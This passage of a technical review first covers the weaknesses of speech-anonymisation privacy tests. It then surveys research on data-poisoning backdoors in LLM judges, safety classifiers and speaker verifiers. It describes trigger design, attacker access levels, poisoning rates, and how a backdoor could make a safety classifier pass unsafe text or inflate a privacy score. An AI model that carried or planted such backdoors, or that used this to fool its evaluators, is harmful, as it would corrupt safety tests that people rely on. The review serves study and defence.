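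The averages also hide differences between speakers. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) found that few speakers were consistently easy or hard to identify. A speaker's risk depended strongly on the anonymiser and the attack, so someone who looks safe under one verifier may be exposed under another.

### How much of the 2026 drop comes from the verifier

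In their 2026 paper on protecting reference recordings, Panariello and colleagues tested B4 and B5 with both the 2024 evaluator and the stronger 2026 one. With the 2026 evaluator, B4's EER fell from 30.3% to 14.3%, and B5's from 34.3% to 21.3%.

The 2024 test used same-gender pairs. The 2026 test also included pairs of a man and a woman, which are easier to tell apart if the anonymiser leaves any sign of the speaker's gender. A lower EER could therefore come from easier pairs as well as from a better verifier, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

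*VoxATtack* used the old pairs, so its results allow a rough estimate of the effect of better training alone. Its retrained ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of 19.3% on B4 and 26.3% on B5. Better training can therefore account for 11 of the 16 points by which the EER fell on B4 and 8 of the 13 on B5, or about two thirds. The remaining five points or so for each anonymiser could come from the mixed pairs, further improvements in the verifier, or both.

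The work on target selection provides limited evidence about the effect of mixed-gender pairs. For private kNN-VC with same-gender targets, the larger verifier's EERs were 22.4% and 17.0% on the 2024 pairs, but 17.4% and 11.8% on a test set that allowed mixed-gender pairs, again a difference of about five points. However, the two test sets differed in other ways, and same-gender targets make mixed-gender pairs especially easy to tell apart. B4 and B5 normally pick their targets at random, which should hide gender better.

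Under the bell-curve model from the previous section, if half of the different-speaker pairs are mixed and the verifier always rejects them, an EER of 19.3% on the old pairs would fall to about 13%, and one of 26.3% to about 18%. Both are below the actual 2026 figures, so mixed pairs could explain all of the remaining drop if the anonymisers reveal gender well enough. Most likely, the better verifier caused most of the drop and the mixed pairs contributed no more than about five points. Running the new verifier on the old pairs would separate the two effects.

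### Spoiling the attacker's reference recordings

The 2026 paper proposes a defence that makes the verifier fail. Panariello and colleagues add faint noise to ordinary recordings before the speakers post them, so that an attacker who later collects them for enrolment can't anonymise them properly.

The noise is designed for a particular anonymiser. B4 and B5 convert speech into codes from a fixed list, and an optimisation program adjusts the noise until at least 95% of the codes change or the program reaches 700 steps. A listener can still follow the original post, but the attacker's anonymised copy is largely unintelligible. Switching to a different anonymiser wouldn't help the attacker much, because the copy would no longer match the trial recordings.

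The table shows EERs with the 2026 verifier. It also shows how many words a speech recogniser got wrong in the protected posts, as a measure of the damage to them.

| Limit on the noise | B4: EER | B4: word errors | B5: EER | B5: word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise added | 14.3% | 1.9% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 20.0% | 2.1% | 26.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 44.5% | 7.0% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
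| No limit | 45.1% | 29.6% | 46.6% | 2.6% |

The defence works well for B5 and does little damage to the posts. For B4, the highest EER comes with many more word errors, although a different speech recogniser had a word error rate of only 6.6% on the same posts.

The researchers also tested B4 with the 2026 verifier against an attacker who knows about the noise and tries to remove it, a step called purification. Adding weak random noise, or cleaning the recordings with a general-purpose AI model called AudioPure, lowered the EER to between 20% and 22%. Stronger random noise damaged the recordings so much that the attack got worse. A third method, DAP, uses a model trained on speech that contains this kind of adversarial noise. It removed almost all of the protection at noise limits up to 0.3.

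The defence protects against an attacker who has only protected recordings and can't clean them. But it doesn't change the anonymised recordings that the user shares, which contain as much information about the speaker as they would without it. An attacker with an unprotected recording of the same person, such as an old post or a recorded phone call, could still expect an EER of about 14% against B4. The proposal assumes that the defender has some control over which recordings the attacker can obtain, which is a strong assumption for anyone whose voice is already online.

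Calling 45% the EER of B4 would therefore be misleading. The organisers define protection by the lowest error rate of any attacker, and by that definition DAP leaves B4 only slightly better protected than it was without the noise. Panariello and colleagues argue that the defence makes an attack take more effort, and a developer could fairly report it as an extra layer with its own assumptions. Panariello describes an earlier version similarly, with part of the higher EER coming from the verifier's poor performance, but this time the defender intends it.

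A dishonest developer could use the same trick to inflate a test score by damaging the enrolment recordings. This is an inference, and there is no known case. The challenge measures intelligibility only on the trial recordings, so the intelligibility score would not reveal the damage, but anyone who listened to the anonymised enrolment recordings would probably hear it.

### The developer's conflict of interest

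The developer of a voice login system has a reason to fix a badly trained verifier, because the product depends on it. Panariello and colleagues note that the developer of an anonymiser has comparatively little incentive to do so, apart from protecting scientific integrity. A developer can stop looking for errors once the result looks good, without meaning to mislead anyone.

Panariello's thesis lists four anonymisers with high initial EERs that later attacks reduced:

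| Anonymiser | First reported EER | EER under a later attack |
|---|---|---|
| B3 | 49.2% | 27.1% |
| C1 | 41.8% | 10.3% |
| T10-2 | 40.8% | 23.2% |
| T25-1 | 39.9% | 24.8% |

The first B3 figure came from a lazy-informed attacker, whose verifier had never trained on anonymised speech, so that drop mostly reflects better testing methods. Nothing suggests that any of these developers acted dishonestly. Xiaoxiao Miao was lead author on the paper that introduced C1 and a co-author on the one that cut its EER to 10%.

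Developers can't catch the problem by listening either. In the 2022 challenge, untrained listeners had an EER of 22% on untreated speech, compared with about 4% for a speaker verifier. On anonymised speech, the listeners' EER was close to 50% for every system, including a simple one that offers little protection against a trained verifier.

A fixed official recipe limits what a developer can change, but the recipe itself may be weak. Tomashenko and colleagues list several limits of the 2024 recipe: it used one type of network with untuned settings, trained it only on speech from the anonymiser under test, and gave it standard audio features, although other studies had found that the timing of speech can also identify people. They recommend that separate, competing teams build the anonymisers and the attacks.

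Using separate teams to attack an anonymiser introduces a different bias. The Attacker Challenge rewarded any cue that lowered the EER, even the subject of an audiobook, which can make an anonymiser look less private than it is. For someone deciding whether to trust the anonymiser, that error is safer than overestimating its privacy.

An independent group could also train one verifier on the output of many anonymisers. One challenge team found that such a verifier performed little better than chance. But *VoxATtack* trained a different verifier on all seven anonymisers plus the original speech, and it did about as well as separate verifiers on most of them. The average EER rose by 1.3 points for B4 and fell by 7.6 points for T10-2.

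The result for T10-2 suggests that developers can influence even an outside team's attack. The organisers had working code for the three baselines, but attackers of the other entries might have only the training speech the entrants supplied. T10-2's training speech broke the randomisation rule. When *VoxATtack* added speech from B4 to it, the average EER on T10-2 fell from 29.0% to 20.6%, a much larger drop than the same approach gave on T12-5 or T25-1. The paper suggests that B4 and T10-2 use similar technology, but says this can't fully explain the pattern. The broken rule might be another reason, since adding speech from a second anonymiser would make any misleading shortcut in the supplied speech less useful. Nobody appears to have tested that explanation. To do so, the organisers would have to run T10-2 themselves and produce properly randomised training speech.

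## Poisoned training data in LLM judges and safety classifiers

The developers in the voice tests weakened their verifiers by mistake, but researchers have also planted errors in LLM judges on purpose by changing the judges' training examples. In the central experiment, *BADJUDGE* (2025), Tong, Wang and colleagues trained judges to give top marks to any answer containing a trigger, however poor.

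The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists no other study that planted a backdoor in a judge, and nobody appears to have published a replication. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from one paper, which has some weak results and a few inconsistent numbers.

### How the trigger reaches the judge

In the attack, the saboteur's chatbot learns to include the trigger in every answer, and the judge learns to give the top score to answers that contain it. The judge scores other chatbots' answers normally because they don't contain the trigger.

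Developers can easily train their own chatbot to produce the trigger, because they control its training. Lowering a rival's score is harder. The judge learns to give the lowest score to answers that contain the trigger, but the trigger must then appear in the rival's answers. Tong and colleagues consider a rival who downloads a poisoned add-on for their model, and they concede that this is less practical.

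The judge's half depends on what the saboteur can reach, and the paper defines three levels of access.

| Access | Example of a saboteur | Chooses the text? | Chooses the scores? | Chooses which examples to poison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Someone who posts text online for developers to collect | Yes | No | No |
| Partial | A malicious annotator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full | Someone who supplies the judge's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

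A saboteur with minimal access can write good answers that contain the trigger and hope that someone else scores them highly. This is a weak way to teach the judge to reward the trigger, since the quality of the answers already explains their scores. A saboteur who works as an annotator can give bad answers high scores. One with full access can poison only examples that previously had lower scores, so that only the trigger explains their new scores.

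The experiment simulated all three levels by editing the data used to fine-tune the judge. This overstates how well the minimal attack would work, because text posted online would normally end up in the much larger pretraining data, where it would have no score attached and would make up only a tiny share.

### What happened to the scores

Tong and colleagues built their main judge by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a small open language model, on 100,000 examples from Feedback-Collection, a dataset of answers with written feedback and scores from 1 to 5. They poisoned 10% of the examples. The chatbot under test was a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, which answered 80 questions from MT-Bench, a standard set of prompts for comparing chatbots. The trigger was a rare word, a writing style or a sentence structure.

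The table shows the chatbot's average score from the judge before and after poisoning.

| Access | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1.3 → 2.3 | 1.6 → 1.2 | 1.4 → 1.3 |
| Partial | 1.4 → 3.0 | 2.4 → 4.6 | 1.4 → 1.7 |
| Full | 1.5 → 4.9 | 1.8 → 4.0 | 1.8 → 4.7 |

This chatbot was poor. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model used as a reference, gave its answers an average score of about 1.6 or 1.7. When the attacker had full access and used the rare word, the poisoned judge gave 75 of the 80 answers the top score.

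With partial access, the style trigger got the top score for 85% of answers, but the sentence-structure trigger did so for only 10%. Minimal access was less effective, and two of the three triggers did not raise the score at all. The third, a rare word, raised it by one point, which the abstract describes as 20% inflation, but only one answer in 80 received a 5.

Small changes in this table may be noise. The unpoisoned judge's average score for answers with the style trigger was 1.55 in one comparison and 2.38 in another. Tong and colleagues write that they averaged the main results over three random seeds, but every percentage in their main table is a multiple of 1.25, as a single run on 80 questions would produce. The large effects are too big to be chance, but the ranking of the triggers is less certain.

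The attack also worked on judges built from two other small models. When the attacker had full access and used the rare word, the average score rose from 1.5 to 4.8 with Qwen1.5-7B and from 1.5 to 4.7 with Llama-3-8B. The trigger also worked outside the chatbot's answer. The judge gave the top score 60% of the time when the trigger was in the question and 67.5% of the time when it was in the scoring instructions. Someone who writes the test questions could therefore set off a backdoor without the chatbot developer's help, although every chatbot that received those questions would benefit.

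### Pushing a rival down

In the rival version of the experiment, full access lowered the average score to between 1.00 and 1.04, and the judge gave at least 96% of answers the lowest score. Partial access had almost as large an effect.

These results are less impressive than they look because the "rival" was the same poor chatbot. Its average score started at 1.3 to 1.5 in the full-access tests, and the unpoisoned judge already gave it the lowest score 69% to 81% of the time. The experiment shows that a trigger can lower an already bad score to the minimum. A poisoned judge might also give a strong rival the lowest score, but the experiment didn't test that.

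With minimal access, the rare word backfired, raising the rival's average score from 1.5 to 1.8 and reducing its share of lowest scores from 69% to 45%.

### Would anyone notice?

To see whether the judge still behaved normally on answers without the trigger, Tong and colleagues measured clean accuracy, which in their test was how often the judge gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini. Before any poisoning it was 42.5%, compared with the 20% expected from picking scores from 1 to 5 at random, so the judge was already mediocre.

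Clean accuracy after poisoning ranged from 20% to 55%. Four of the attacks meant to help the saboteur's chatbot got it the top score more than half the time, and three of them did visible damage:

| Trigger and access | Share of top scores | Clean accuracy after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word, full | 93.8% | 45.0% |
| Sentence structure, full | 87.5% | 25.0% |
| Writing style, partial | 85.0% | 23.8% |
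| Writing style, full | 62.5% | 33.8% |

The rare word did no measurable harm to the judge, but it is also the easiest trigger for a human reader to spot. The two triggers that blend into the text, style and sentence structure, made the judge worse at its ordinary work. This is probably because the same styles and structures also appear in normal answers, and a judge that has learned to reward them will misjudge some of those answers.

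In the rival tests, clean accuracy fell in all nine cases, by an average of about 10 points. With a sample of only 80 questions, any single drop is weak evidence, but drops in all nine cases are unlikely to be chance. A saboteur may be harder to catch when promoting their own system than when attacking someone else's.

Tong and colleagues attribute the changes in clean accuracy partly to variance and call the attack stealthy. Their results support the claim of stealth for the rare-word trigger, which also left clean accuracy unchanged in the Qwen and Llama judges. For the other triggers, a competent check against a reference judge could well have raised suspicion.

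### How many poisoned examples it takes

The paper's best-known result is that poisoning 1% of the training data is enough to inflate the judge's scores. According to the main text, the average score rose from 1.4 to 4.6, the judge gave the top score 81% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by about 5 points. An appendix table gives different figures for the same experiment, with the score rising from 2.0 to 4.5, the top score given 76% of the time, and clean accuracy falling from 45% to 22.5%.

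Both versions show that the backdoor worked, but they differ on whether the judge would still have passed a basic check. Clean accuracy in the appendix is barely above random guessing. At other poisoning rates, it follows no steady trend: 24% at a rate of 2%, 35% at 5%, 45% at 10% and 28% at 20%.

A 1% poisoning rate can still mean many poisoned examples, such as 1,000 in a dataset of 100,000. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested backdoors that make chatbots obey harmful requests, and found that success in fine-tuning depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. If judges behave the same way, 1,000 examples might also be enough in a much larger dataset. But 1% of a dataset with 5,000 examples is only 50, and the BadJudge result is weak evidence about whether 50 would work.

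### Judges that compare two answers

Many evaluations use pairwise judges, which pick the better of two answers. Tong and colleagues trained one and had it compare their chatbot with Gemma-9b, a Google model. With full access and the rare word, the chatbot's win rate rose from 22.5% to 95%.

The other attacks were much less effective. With full access, the style and sentence-structure triggers lowered the win rate, to 10% and 6% respectively. Attacks with partial access failed with all three triggers. With minimal access, the rare-word trigger raised the win rate from 19% to 31%.

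The successful attack also cut the judge's clean accuracy from 79% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. A tester who compared this judge with any decent reference would probably have rejected it.

The paper nonetheless suggests that a saboteur could compromise a judge trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots, by poisoning 1% of the data (2,400 questions and 900 votes). This calculation assumes full access. An ordinary visitor would have something closer to partial access, and attacks with partial access failed in the pairwise test even when 10% of the data was poisoned.

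### A poisoned safety classifier

The evidence for a stealthy backdoor is stronger for safety classifiers. Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of a one-billion-parameter Llama guard model's training data so that it would label toxic prompts as safe when they contained a trigger.

| | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text labelled safe, with the trigger | 45.0% | 82.9% |
| Clean accuracy | 92.7% | 92.7% |

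The abstract gives 89% for the first figure after poisoning, and part of the running text gives 83.9%. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* repeats both numbers in different places. The table gives 82.9%, which is the safest number to use because the table is the most detailed source.

The starting figure of 45% needs explanation. An unpoisoned classifier that missed 45% of all unsafe text could reach 92.7% accuracy only if at most 16% of the test set was unsafe. The trigger may also confuse even a clean classifier. Or the 45% may include safe text, because the paper defines attack success as how often the desired label appears, and a clean classifier should label safe text as safe. In that case, the backdoor's effect on unsafe text would be larger than the 38 points in the table.

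If the figures are taken at face value, the classifier's sensitivity to text with the trigger fell from 0.55 to 0.17. The formula for the measured unsafe rate shows how this drop could affect a safety test, assuming the classifier does as badly on chatbot replies as it did on prompts.

In the earlier example, defences A and B have true unsafe rates of 20% and 10%. With the false-alarm rate kept at 5%, the classifier measures 15.0% for A and 10.0% for B before poisoning. If all of A's replies contain the trigger, A's measured rate falls to 0.2 × 0.17 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 7.4% while B's stays at 10.0%, so the more dangerous defence looks safer. If the trigger also stops the classifier from flagging A's safe replies, which seems likely, A's measured rate is only 3.4%.

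A would catch up with B if about two thirds of its unsafe replies contained the trigger. The classifier's clean accuracy would look the same throughout, to within 0.02 percentage points.

*Rapid Poison* reports that poisoning 1% of the training data of a classifier that detects jailbreaks (attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards) can flip nearly all the targeted labels. The poisoning could make the classifier either miss jailbreaks or flag harmless text.

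### Whether larger models resist

*BadJudge* tested only small models. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, the models acted as safety classifiers and labeled messages with a single word. The table shows how often the strongest backdoor at each size made the model label an unsafe message as safe.

| Model | Parameters | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
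|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 1% | 100% |
| OLMo-3 | 7 billion | 14% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 1% | 15% |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 billion | 8% | 96% |

The largest model was almost as vulnerable as the smallest, so testers can't rely on size for protection. Llama-3.1 resisted this backdoor, but it was the most vulnerable of the six models when Hughes and colleagues tried one that makes a chatbot obey harmful requests. A model that resists one backdoor may therefore be vulnerable to another.

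Not all of these are clear examples of a backdoor. In one Qwen3 classifier, 97% of randomly chosen words also made the model label unsafe messages as safe. It had apparently learned to react to almost any extra word, so a tester could trigger the failure by accident. The 70-billion-parameter result is more worrying because its trigger clearly had a stronger effect than random words.

### Bias without a trigger

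A saboteur can also make a judge generally biased, without a hidden signal. LLM judges already have several known biases. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests for authority bias by adding made-up citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers, and for bandwagon bias by telling the judge what most people think. A judge with these biases scores an answer higher for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct.

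*BiasTrojan*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traces such biases to patterns that occur naturally in pretraining text and that current data-cleaning methods don't detect. The researchers concentrated these patterns into a few hundred training examples, using pairs of better and worse answers and fake chains of reasoning. These examples biased six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The bias spread to subjects outside the training examples and survived extensive further training.

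A few hundred is fewer than the 1,000 poisoned examples in BadJudge's smallest test, although the two papers measure different things and BadJudge didn't look for the smallest number that would work. It may be easier to strengthen a tendency the model already has than to teach it a new rule.

A general bias is less targeted than a backdoor, which helps only answers containing the trigger. A judge biased towards citations helps every system that uses them, including the saboteur's rivals, so the saboteur gains only if their own system cites sources more often. That could be easy to arrange, and frequent citations look far less suspicious than repeated use of an odd word.

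Suppose a biased judge has a sensitivity of 0.5 on unsafe replies that cite an authority and 0.9 on other unsafe replies. If 60% of A's unsafe replies cite an authority and 10% of B's do, A's measured unsafe rate falls from 22% to 17.2% and B's from 13.5% to 13.1%. In this invented example, the bias cuts the gap between the two defences by about half without reversing their order. If the defences were closer, it could reverse their order.

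Deliberate poisoning is harder to prove when the resulting bias could also have come from ordinary training data. A judge that favors citations might have learned to do so from ordinary web text, whereas there are few innocent explanations for a judge that always gives full marks to answers containing a particular rare word. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues describe a bias that nobody planted. When asked to rate only how persuasive an argument was, judges gave higher scores to a bare assertion that matched beliefs they had acquired in training than to a well-made argument against it.

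Some poisoning needs no inserted trigger but is narrower than a general bias. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) fine-tuned two small models to sort computer-security alerts, using data that taught them to dismiss one group of alerts. The poisoned models scored higher on the evaluation data but consistently misclassified the targeted alerts, even though nothing had been added to those alerts to trigger the error. A security team comparing models by test score would therefore have had reason to choose a poisoned one.

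The effect was easier to see in the Llama model than in the Qwen model. After clean fine-tuning, Llama already misclassified 20% of the targeted alerts and Qwen 71%, so much of Qwen's blind spot existed before the poisoning. An LLM judge with a similar blind spot for one kind of harmful request would overrate any defence that fails mainly on that kind.

A saboteur may not need access to the training data. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes an attack that only rewrites the judge's scoring instructions. The attack lowered judges' accuracy by up to 27.9% on harmlessness tasks, while they still performed acceptably on the benchmark used to check them. Independent evaluators rated the biased instructions as better written than the originals.

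### Judges that reason first

Many newer judges reason through a problem before giving a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared models with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning made them more robust to every bias tested, including biases toward longer answers and majority opinions. The models were not poisoned, so the result may not apply to judges that have been tampered with.

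Reasoning before scoring may not protect a judge from a backdoor. BadJudge's judges wrote feedback on each answer before scoring it, and the backdoor still worked. BiasTrojan's training examples included fake reasoning, which suggests that a judge can learn to produce reasoning that supports the attacker's chosen verdict. However, written feedback is much shorter than the reasoning of current models, and nobody appears to have tested whether a backdoored judge with a modern reasoning mode would follow the trigger, ignore it or mention it in its reasoning.

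## Backdoors in speaker verifiers and what they would do to a privacy score

A backdoored LLM judge gives a reply the wrong score, but a speaker verifier only produces embeddings, so a backdoor in a verifier has to move those embeddings. The effect on a privacy score depends on where they move. All the published attacks on verifiers are designed to help an intruder pass a voice login.

### Why a verifier is harder to attack than a classifier

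A speaker classifier picks a name from a fixed list of people in its training data. To plant a backdoor, a saboteur adds a trigger to some training recordings and labels them as one person. The classifier then gives that person's name when the trigger is present. Cai, Zhang and colleagues note in *Modulation-Based Backdoors* (2026) that most backdoor research on speaker recognition covers this case. Their triggers, slow variations in the loudness or frequency of speech, worked about 95% to 99% of the time on four models after they poisoned 5% of the training data.

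A speaker verifier compares recordings of people who weren't in its training data, rather than choosing a name from a fixed list. In a login system, these people enrol after training, and in a privacy test, they come from a separate part of the corpus. A saboteur can't label training recordings with their names, so the trigger has to produce an embedding close to theirs without using them in training.

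### Attacks on voice login

Zhai, Li and colleagues published the first backdoor attack on speaker verification in *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification* (2020). They sorted the training speakers into 20 groups with similar voices and gave each group its own faint tone as a trigger. An enrolled user who wasn't in the training data probably sounds like one of the groups, so an intruder plays all 20 tones in turn and gets in if the verifier accepts any of them. For comparison, they tried a single tone for all speakers. Both attacks poisoned 15% of the training data.

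| Verifier and recordings | EER before poisoning | One tone: EER | One tone: success | 20 tones: EER | 20 tones: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 4.3% | 7.7% | 0% | 5.3% | 63.5% |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 3.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 4.0% | 47.3% |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 12.0% | 21.1% | 99.5% | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 11.3% | 19.7% | 2.5% | 15.7% | 45.0% |

The EERs are for ordinary speech without the trigger. The single tone worked on only one verifier, which it badly damaged. Training pushes the tone's embedding toward every speaker's at once, which pulls different speakers' embeddings together.

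*CBW* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, uses the backdoor as a watermark so that the owner of a speech dataset can check whether a company trained a verifier on it without permission. When the researchers tied one noise to all speakers in an ECAPA-TDNN, the EER on ordinary speech rose from 2.8% to 16.8% and the verifier never accepted the trigger. This result would not help an intruder, but it would suit a saboteur who only wants a weak evaluator. However, anyone who tested the verifier on ordinary speech would see the damage.

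In *MASTERKEY*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a single trigger, a synthesised spoken sentence with an embedding close to the average of all the speakers in a public dataset. After they poisoned 15% of the training data, six types of verifier each accepted this sentence as the voice of between 71% and 100% of 310 people who were not in that data.

The backdoor explains only part of those numbers. An unpoisoned ECAPA-TDNN accepted the sentence as a match for 64% of the 310 people, and poisoning raised this to 71% or 80%, depending on the training method. Poisoning also raised the model's EER on ordinary speech from 5.6% to between 9.6% and 12.4%.

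Later work suggests that these attacks are less reliable on large datasets. Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, report that the grouping method failed on VoxCeleb2, which has 5,994 training speakers, versus a few hundred in the earlier tests. They used short clicks, like those of a pen or a keyboard, and tied each one to a different training speaker. In a classifier, a single click worked 97% of the time. When they used 20 clicks in a verifier to impersonate people outside the training data, most had success rates below 20%.

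The clicks worked much better when the researchers chose victims who sounded very much like a training speaker. Several clicks then succeeded more than 90% of the time, though others still failed, and such close matches are rare. The verifier's equal error rate on ordinary speech hardly changed, rising from 2.38% to at most 2.61%, so a routine accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor.

### Voice conversion as the trigger

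Most anonymisers are voice converters. If voice conversion can be a trigger, a saboteur would not need to add anything to the test recordings, because the anonymiser would add the trigger in normal use.

Ye, Mao and colleagues tested voice conversion as a backdoor trigger in *Fake the Real* (2023). They converted 1% of the training recordings into one chosen voice and labelled them all as the same person. Two speaker classifiers trained on this data then assigned that person's label to speech converted into the chosen voice more than 99% of the time, while their accuracy on ordinary speech fell by less than one percentage point. Ten listeners noticed nothing abnormal in the converted recordings.

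Speech converted using a different sample of the target voice still activated the backdoor 92% to almost 100% of the time, but speech converted into other voices did so at most 12% of the time. The target speaker's real speech never activated it. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the combination of the target voice and the conversion, rather than either alone.

This limits how far the result applies to anonymisers, which usually spread their output over many pseudo-speakers. Suppose an anonymiser picks at random from 100 voices, and one of them is a trigger that gives a pair the lowest possible score. About 1% of pairs would be affected, and under the bell-curve model used earlier, an EER of 14% would rise by less than half a percentage point. A useful trigger would have to be a feature shared by all of the anonymiser's output.

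A processing step can act as a backdoor's trigger, at least in a classifier. In *GDBACK*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) passed recordings through a fixed filter that delays some frequencies slightly more than others but leaves their loudness almost unchanged. The filtered recordings differ from one another as much as the originals did, but the backdoor still worked more than 94% of the time in all six combinations of model and dataset, and 97% of the time on average. An anonymiser's final component, which generates the sound wave, might leave a similar trace on everything it produces.

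The evidence from real verifiers is weaker. Li and colleagues tied a voice-conversion trigger to all training speakers in three verifiers. The verifiers then accepted speech with the trigger as a given enrolled person only 7% to 24% of the time. The ECAPA-TDNN's EER on ordinary speech stayed close to normal, at 3.0%. Li and colleagues were measuring impersonation, so they did not check whether the verifiers could still tell converted speakers apart, which is what matters for a privacy score.

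### Backdoors that survive anonymisation

The most direct test of anonymised speech comes from speech recognition. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) made a person's natural voice the trigger in speech recognisers and in language models that accept audio. They first trained each model to distinguish speakers, then taught it to replace one person's transcripts with a fixed phrase. They backdoored the speech recogniser Whisper-medium using two minutes of real recordings of the actor Judi Dench and 18 minutes of synthetic ones. The backdoor activated on 90% of her unseen recordings and on 2% of other people's.

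The researchers then anonymised the target's speech with two methods from the VoicePrivacy Challenge software. McAdams shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps the rhythm and intonation. ASR-BN regenerates the words in a different voice. Both methods suppressed the backdoor until they added anonymised recordings of the target to the poisoned training data. The table shows how often the backdoor activated for another actor, Dev Patel.

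| Speech given to the model | Whisper-medium | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original voice, ordinary backdoor | 55% | 42% |
| McAdams, ordinary backdoor | 7% | 10% |
| McAdams, after adding anonymised speech to training | 74% | 90% |
| ASR-BN, ordinary backdoor | 0% | 1% |
| ASR-BN, after adding anonymised speech to training | 64% | 84% |

The adapted backdoors activated more often on his anonymised speech than the ordinary ones had on his real voice. Anonymisation removes much of the information about who is speaking, so this would be odd if the models were still recognising him. They may instead have learned to react to anonymised speech in general. Krčo and colleagues describe adding anonymised recordings only of the target, and they give no activation rate for other people's anonymised recordings, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

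A saboteur of a privacy evaluator would want the backdoor to react to everyone's anonymised speech, even though this would be a flaw in an attack on a voice login or a transcription service. But these models produce text, so the result may not carry over to a network trained to produce speaker embeddings.

### From impersonation to a privacy score

If an anonymiser's output triggers a backdoor in the verifier, we can infer the effect on the EER in simple cases, but nobody has measured it.

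The simplest case is a test that anonymises only the trial recordings. If they all carry the trigger and the backdoor maps every triggered recording to the same point, each one gets the same score against a given person, whoever is speaking. Scores for same-speaker and different-speaker pairs then can't be told apart, and the EER goes to about 50%. A trigger like the MasterKey sentence, which lets an intruder pass as almost anyone, would make an anonymiser look almost perfect.

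Current tests also anonymise the enrolment recordings, which lowers the EER considerably even with an uncompromised verifier. *Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative* (2020) reports EERs of 47% to 58% for one anonymiser when the enrolment recordings were left alone, and 26% to 37% when they were anonymised too. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) reports that the best system in the competition that followed had an EER of only 37.79% when both sets of recordings were anonymised.

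When both recordings contain the trigger, both embeddings move, and they may keep their positions relative to each other. Suppose each embedding starts as a speaker part of length 1. The backdoor shrinks that part to length b and adds a part of length a, which is the same for every recording and at right angles to all the speaker parts. If two recordings had a cosine similarity of x before, their new similarity is

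(a² + b² × x) / (a² + b²)

With a = 3 and b = 1, a same-speaker pair that scored 0.70 now scores 0.97, and a different-speaker pair that scored 0.10 now scores 0.91. A login system with the 0.75 threshold that Guo and colleagues used would accept both. The same-speaker pair still scores higher, because the formula keeps all pairs in the same order as long as b is above zero. A backdoor can therefore make a login system accept the wrong speaker without changing the EER or the privacy score based on it.

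Real embeddings are less tidy, and enrolment embeddings are averages of several recordings, so the EER might change slightly. It will rise substantially only if the backdoor removes or scrambles the information about the speaker.

| Effect of the trigger on an embedding | EER if only trials are anonymised | EER if both sides are anonymised |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the same part to every recording | About the same | About the same |
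| Replaces the speaker part with one fixed point | About 50% | About 50% |
| Replaces the speaker part with the pseudo-speaker's voice | About 50% | About 50%, if the two sides use unrelated pseudo-speakers |
| Does either of these replacements on some recordings only | Rises partway | Rises partway |

The published success rates are a poor guide to which of these would happen, because they count how often a trigger passes a threshold, while the EER depends on the order of the scores. Zhai and Guo also tested their attacks by playing the trigger alone, so there was no real speaker whose information could be lost. Fortier and colleagues added their clicks to real speech but counted only successful impersonations.

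A saboteur's most convenient option is probably to make the verifier recognise the pseudo-speaker instead of the original speaker. *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022) requires different pseudo-speakers for the enrolment and trial recordings, so two recordings of the same person would look no more alike to this verifier than recordings of two strangers. The verifier for the anonymiser C1 learned something similar by accident, so a saboteur could pass the sabotage off as a training mistake.

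### What stands in the saboteur's way

The last stage of training works against such a backdoor. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) requires the verifier to be trained on the anonymiser's own output, so every training recording contains the intended trigger and is correctly labelled with the original speaker. This rewards the verifier for finding the information that the backdoor hides. A saboteur would have to plant a backdoor in the base checkpoint that survives this fine-tuning, which the next section discusses, or poison the fine-tuning data too.

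Someone who can change the labels in that data may not need a trigger, because every recording in the privacy test is anonymised and wrong labels alone would weaken the verifier. But a backdoor could let one poisoned checkpoint favour a particular anonymiser and still perform well on the others.

If the backdoor did survive, triggering it in a privacy test would make the verifier fail to recognise anonymised speakers, which is also what happens when an anonymiser works. The problem would therefore be harder to notice than in a login system, where a triggered backdoor visibly lets the wrong person in. A good result on untreated speech would be little reassurance, because the 2022 plan takes that figure from a separate verifier trained on original recordings, not the one that produces the privacy score.

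### The missing experiment

A search of preprints in December 2026 found no reports of a backdoor in a voice-privacy evaluator, though unpublished work or work published elsewhere could exist. A fairly small experiment would show whether the attack is possible.

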